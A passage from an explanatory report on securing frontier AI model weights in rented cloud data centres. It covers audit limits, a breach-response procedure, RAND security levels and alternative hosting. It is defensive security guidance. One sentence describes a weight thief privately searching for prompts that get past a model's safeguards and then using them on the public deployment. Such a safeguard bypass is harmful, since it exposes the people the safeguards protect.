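The standards also fit AI poorly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares SOC 2, SP 800-53 and other common standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It concludes that they are a sound foundation but were not designed for this purpose. They don't cover access to checkpoints well enough, and they assume a company can inspect traffic at points that don't exist in the networks between accelerators. The analysis considers only data centres with a single owner and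 tenant, and a shared cloud is more complicated.

The developer should still read an audit report closely, checking that it covers the exact services and regions in the segment and looking for exceptions the auditors noted and subcontractors they left out. A SOC 2 report also lists the duties that the auditors assumed customers would perform, which may include some the developer thought the provider was handling.

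Audits may improve. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field needs most, and audit methods designed for AI companies came seventh. Three of the authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells such audits. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had affected the recommendations.

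### When the provider announces a flaw

Attackers can move from a provider to its customer very quickly. Fireworks AI, which hosts and fine-tunes models for other businesses, said that someone broke into a cloud provider hosting its research machines on 23 October. According to a news digest from Rackspace, the attacker used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines the next day. Fireworks reported no effect on its inference or training products. A developer in that position has no time to invent a procedure, so it should write and rehearse one in advance:

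1. **Save the logs.** In the first hour, stop all automatic deletion and copy the sign-in, storage, key and network logs to the separate log account. Ask the provider in writing to keep its own.
2. **Find the dependencies.** Look up the affected service in an inventory made when the segment was built. The inventory should include indirect dependencies, such as Entra ID's use of Cosmos DB, which won't appear on any bill.
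3. **Cut off what the flaw can reach.** This may mean closing a network path, disabling a root key or stopping a training run. Someone on duty needs the authority to do this at night, because idle accelerators are expensive and people will argue for waiting.
4. **Replace credentials from the top down.** Start with administrators' logins and second factors, then the identities of pipelines and other programs, then storage passwords, and finally the root and data keys. In the opposite order, an intruder who still controls an administrator's account can simply collect the new keys.
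5. **Look for what an intruder left behind.** Check for new accounts, sign-in providers, replication rules and shared snapshots. Compare each server's software with the approved image and rebuild any server that differs.
6. **Decide whether to treat the weights as stolen.**

The decision depends first on what the flaw exposed. If an intruder could have taken only ciphertext, and the root key was somewhere the flaw couldn't reach, new credentials are probably enough. If the intruder could have reached readable weights, or ciphertext together with its data keys, theft is possible even when nobody finds a trace of it. The developer should then treat the weights as stolen if

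chance of theft > cost of precautions ÷ harm the precautions would prevent if the theft is real.

If the precautions cost $5 million and would prevent $200 million of harm, the threshold is 2.5 percent. In the earlier example, a thorough search that found nothing left about a 1 percent chance of theft, so this developer could carry on as before. A poor search left about an 8 percent chance, so the developer should act as if the weights were stolen. A developer with poor logs may therefore have to pay for precautions against a theft that never happened.

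A developer that treats its weights as stolen should tell law enforcement, which RAND recommends even when a severe breach is only suspected, and warn anyone the likely misuse would harm. It should also strengthen the filters that run outside the model, to protect the version still in service. A thief with the weights can experiment privately until they find prompts that get past the model's safeguards, then use those prompts on the public version.

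New facts may also emerge after the decision. In its 9 October bulletin about a separate breach of its systems, Fireworks mentioned only secrets used in evaluation jobs. Rackspace reports that a month later Fireworks added account information and, for a limited number of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. A customer that had closed its investigation in October would have had to reopen it with whatever logs it still had.

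### Which attackers a segment can stop

RAND defines each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system can probably stop. The table applies these levels to a hyperscaler segment that passes all ten tests, uses reserved machines and encrypts checkpoints before upload. Nobody has measured these outcomes, so the last two columns are judgements.

| Level | Attackers | Without confidential computing | With it |
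|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Yes | Yes |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Yes | Yes |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | Probably, except for insiders at the provider | Probably, including most provider engineers who work remotely |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Probably not | Some of them |
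| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No | No |

Even SL3 is hard to meet on a hyperscaler. RAND asks for a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud (AWS's separate regions for US government work), rather than standard AWS. The machines that hold weights or keys shouldn't be shared with other organisations. No third-party service should have access to the weights, which on a literal reading rules out server-side encryption. The developer or a specialist firm, rather than the building's owner, should also handle physical security, which a hyperscaler's tenant can't arrange.

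RAND offers these lists as benchmarks, not a standard, so a developer can reasonably argue that a hyperscaler's guards are as good as hired ones. That is probably true against criminals. A firmer test may be coming, since the agenda for NIST's workshop on AI data centres included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

At SL4 the gap is much wider. RAND suspected in 2024 that the required isolation was "not feasible with standard service from cloud providers", though a more specialised service might provide it. The developer's hardware must have at least its own room, with four independent layers of protection and a physical cap on all outgoing data. RAND's example of a cap is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, or 100 gigabytes for the 2-terabyte checkpoint. The million-user text service described earlier would send that much in less than four days.

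SL4 also includes confidential computing, but RAND specifies hardware that resists physical attack, and DDRop showed that current processors don't. Confidential computing therefore makes theft much harder for many of the provider's engineers but doesn't raise the segment to SL4. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked confidential computing fourth in importance. They also wanted a tamper-proof hardware module built to hold weights, which would address physical attacks more directly.

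The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The "probably not" for SL4 is therefore less certain than the answers above it.

### Why the SL5 draft doesn't fit ordinary cloud tenancy

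The SL5 draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind it, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on preparations that take years, such as buildings and hardware.

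The draft's network is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. It contains "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can use the protected weights directly. Each enclave is in a single building, and a physical limit on its outgoing bandwidth makes copying the weights out too slow to be worthwhile. This design conflicts in several ways with how a cloud works.

If a server were behind an air gap, the provider's control plane couldn't start, repair or update it in the usual way. Cloud storage commonly keeps copies of a file in several buildings so that a fire doesn't destroy it, but an enclave can't extend beyond one building. A tenant also has no right to replace the provider's cables with slower ones.

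Staff are just as much of a problem. The draft requires two people with the developer's highest internal clearance to be present whenever anyone is in the protected area, and everyone else needs an escort, including a cloud technician who comes to change a disk. The draft also lets software run in an enclave only if it has passed testing and has an approved signature, but a hyperscaler updates its hypervisor without asking its tenants.

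The network also has no publicly accessible parts. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that uses its models internally for AI research and whose most valuable model may never serve the public. A chatbot with a million users would have to run on a different model, outside the network.

Moving one finished checkpoint between enclaves is fairly easy, since 2 terabytes fits on a single encrypted drive that a courier can carry. Training one model across several sites is much harder, because the sites normally exchange data constantly. The draft suggests daily exchanges by courier as a speculative solution and lists the problem as an open question. It also expresses doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

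A hyperscaler could build a site like this for one customer, but that would be closer to commissioning a building than to renting servers.

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents an SL5 design that RAND says can be built today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects some of them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check critical components. It is for running trained models, so training has to happen elsewhere. Its software is fixed, and its connections and physical access are tightly limited. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so the evidence so far is for a design, not a working building.

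NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, assumes many tenants, so it fits an ordinary cloud more closely. But it analyses threats and suggests remedies without setting levels or a pass mark, and it leaves the building, its power and cooling, and its staff to other work. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, notes that the draft says operators, tenants and model owners share responsibility for security, but focuses more on what operators should do. A tenant can use the draft to work out what to ask its provider.

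### Where else the weights could go

A developer that isn't satisfied with an ordinary segment has several alternatives. The prices and waiting times below are rough because they depend heavily on the market for accelerators.

| Alternative | Who is newly trusted | Extra cost | Delay | Lost capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated hosts | Nobody | Low | Days to weeks | Little |
| Bare metal, without the provider's usual hypervisor | Whoever resets the firmware between customers | Low to moderate | Weeks | Fewer machine types, slower replacement |
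| Government cloud region | The region's separate staff | Moderate | Months, if the developer is eligible | Fewer accelerators, often older ones |
| Disconnected cloud region | The site's operators and whoever carries updates in | High | A year or more | Most of it, including normal public service |
| Colocation: the developer's servers in a rented space | The building's owner, hardware suppliers and the developer's own technicians | High | Around a year | Quick expansion |
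| An owned site | Builders, suppliers, guards and technicians | Highest | Several years | Quick expansion |
| Keys and data with different providers | The second provider | Low | Weeks | Little, but an outage at either stops loading |

Dedicated hosts are the easiest improvement. A virtual machine with eight GPUs often takes up a whole server already, so reserving the server may cost little extra. This keeps other tenants off the hardware but doesn't change the provider's control plane, storage or staff.

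A bare-metal customer controls the whole server and shares no hypervisor with others, but the server's previous customer had the same control. Guo and Tomlinson warn that such a customer may be able to alter the firmware, the software that starts the machine, and that the change can survive a new operating system or disk. The developer should ask how the provider restores and checks firmware before handing over a server.

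A government region changes which staff the provider uses more than it limits their access. It doesn't guarantee that they are competently supervised, since the "digital escorts" that ProPublica described worked on Microsoft's cloud for the US Defense Department.

Storing keys and data with different companies is cheap and useful if the developer encrypts checkpoints before upload, because a thief then has to break into both companies. The arrangement may also need another supplier. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, written for models that run on another organisation's machines, assigns attestation and key release to a separate software provider, which the developer has to trust not to approve the wrong machine.

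With colocation or an owned site, the developer can install the separate room and slow cable that SL4 requires, but it also becomes responsible for securing its hardware supply chain. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, recommends that the Commerce Department map where AI data centres get their parts and discourage buying them from China. Owning the building doesn't make it safe, either. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that concluded that neither existing data centres nor the AI labs could stop state-level attackers from stealing weights.

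An isolated site also protects the weights better than it protects the knowledge of how to make them, because employees take that knowledge home. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats protecting this knowledge as a separate problem, and says that doing so against the most capable states could require limits on remote work, travel and communication.

### The case for staying with a hyperscaler

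Most developers would struggle to match a hyperscaler's security staff. RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger, for SL3, and about 100 people for SL4. A company with 200 employees would need 24 for SL3, or about one employee in eight. A hyperscaler can spread the cost of a much larger team over all its customers.

The provider can also repair all its customers' systems at once. Microsoft fixed the Actor token flaw worldwide three days after Mollema reported it, and customers didn't have to install anything. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives a company seven days to install a critical update on its production systems. Speed is becoming more important because, according to Guo and Tomlinson, attackers now start exploiting published flaws much sooner than they did in 2018.

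Some of these flaws exist only because the cloud is shared. A developer with its own servers would have had no Cosmos Master Key to worry about, but it would have to fix the flaws in its own equipment without a hyperscaler's help. A small team that leaves the cloud too early could easily be less secure against criminals, who are more likely to attack it than a state is.

A developer that mainly fears criminals, industrial spies and its own insiders should stay in the rented cloud, reserve whole machines, encrypt the weights before uploading them, and keep the root key with someone other than the provider. A developer that expects a capable state to want its best model should start planning a colocated or owned site at least a year or two before that model exists, beginning by hiring the people who will run it. It can keep serving less valuable models from the cloud in the meantime.
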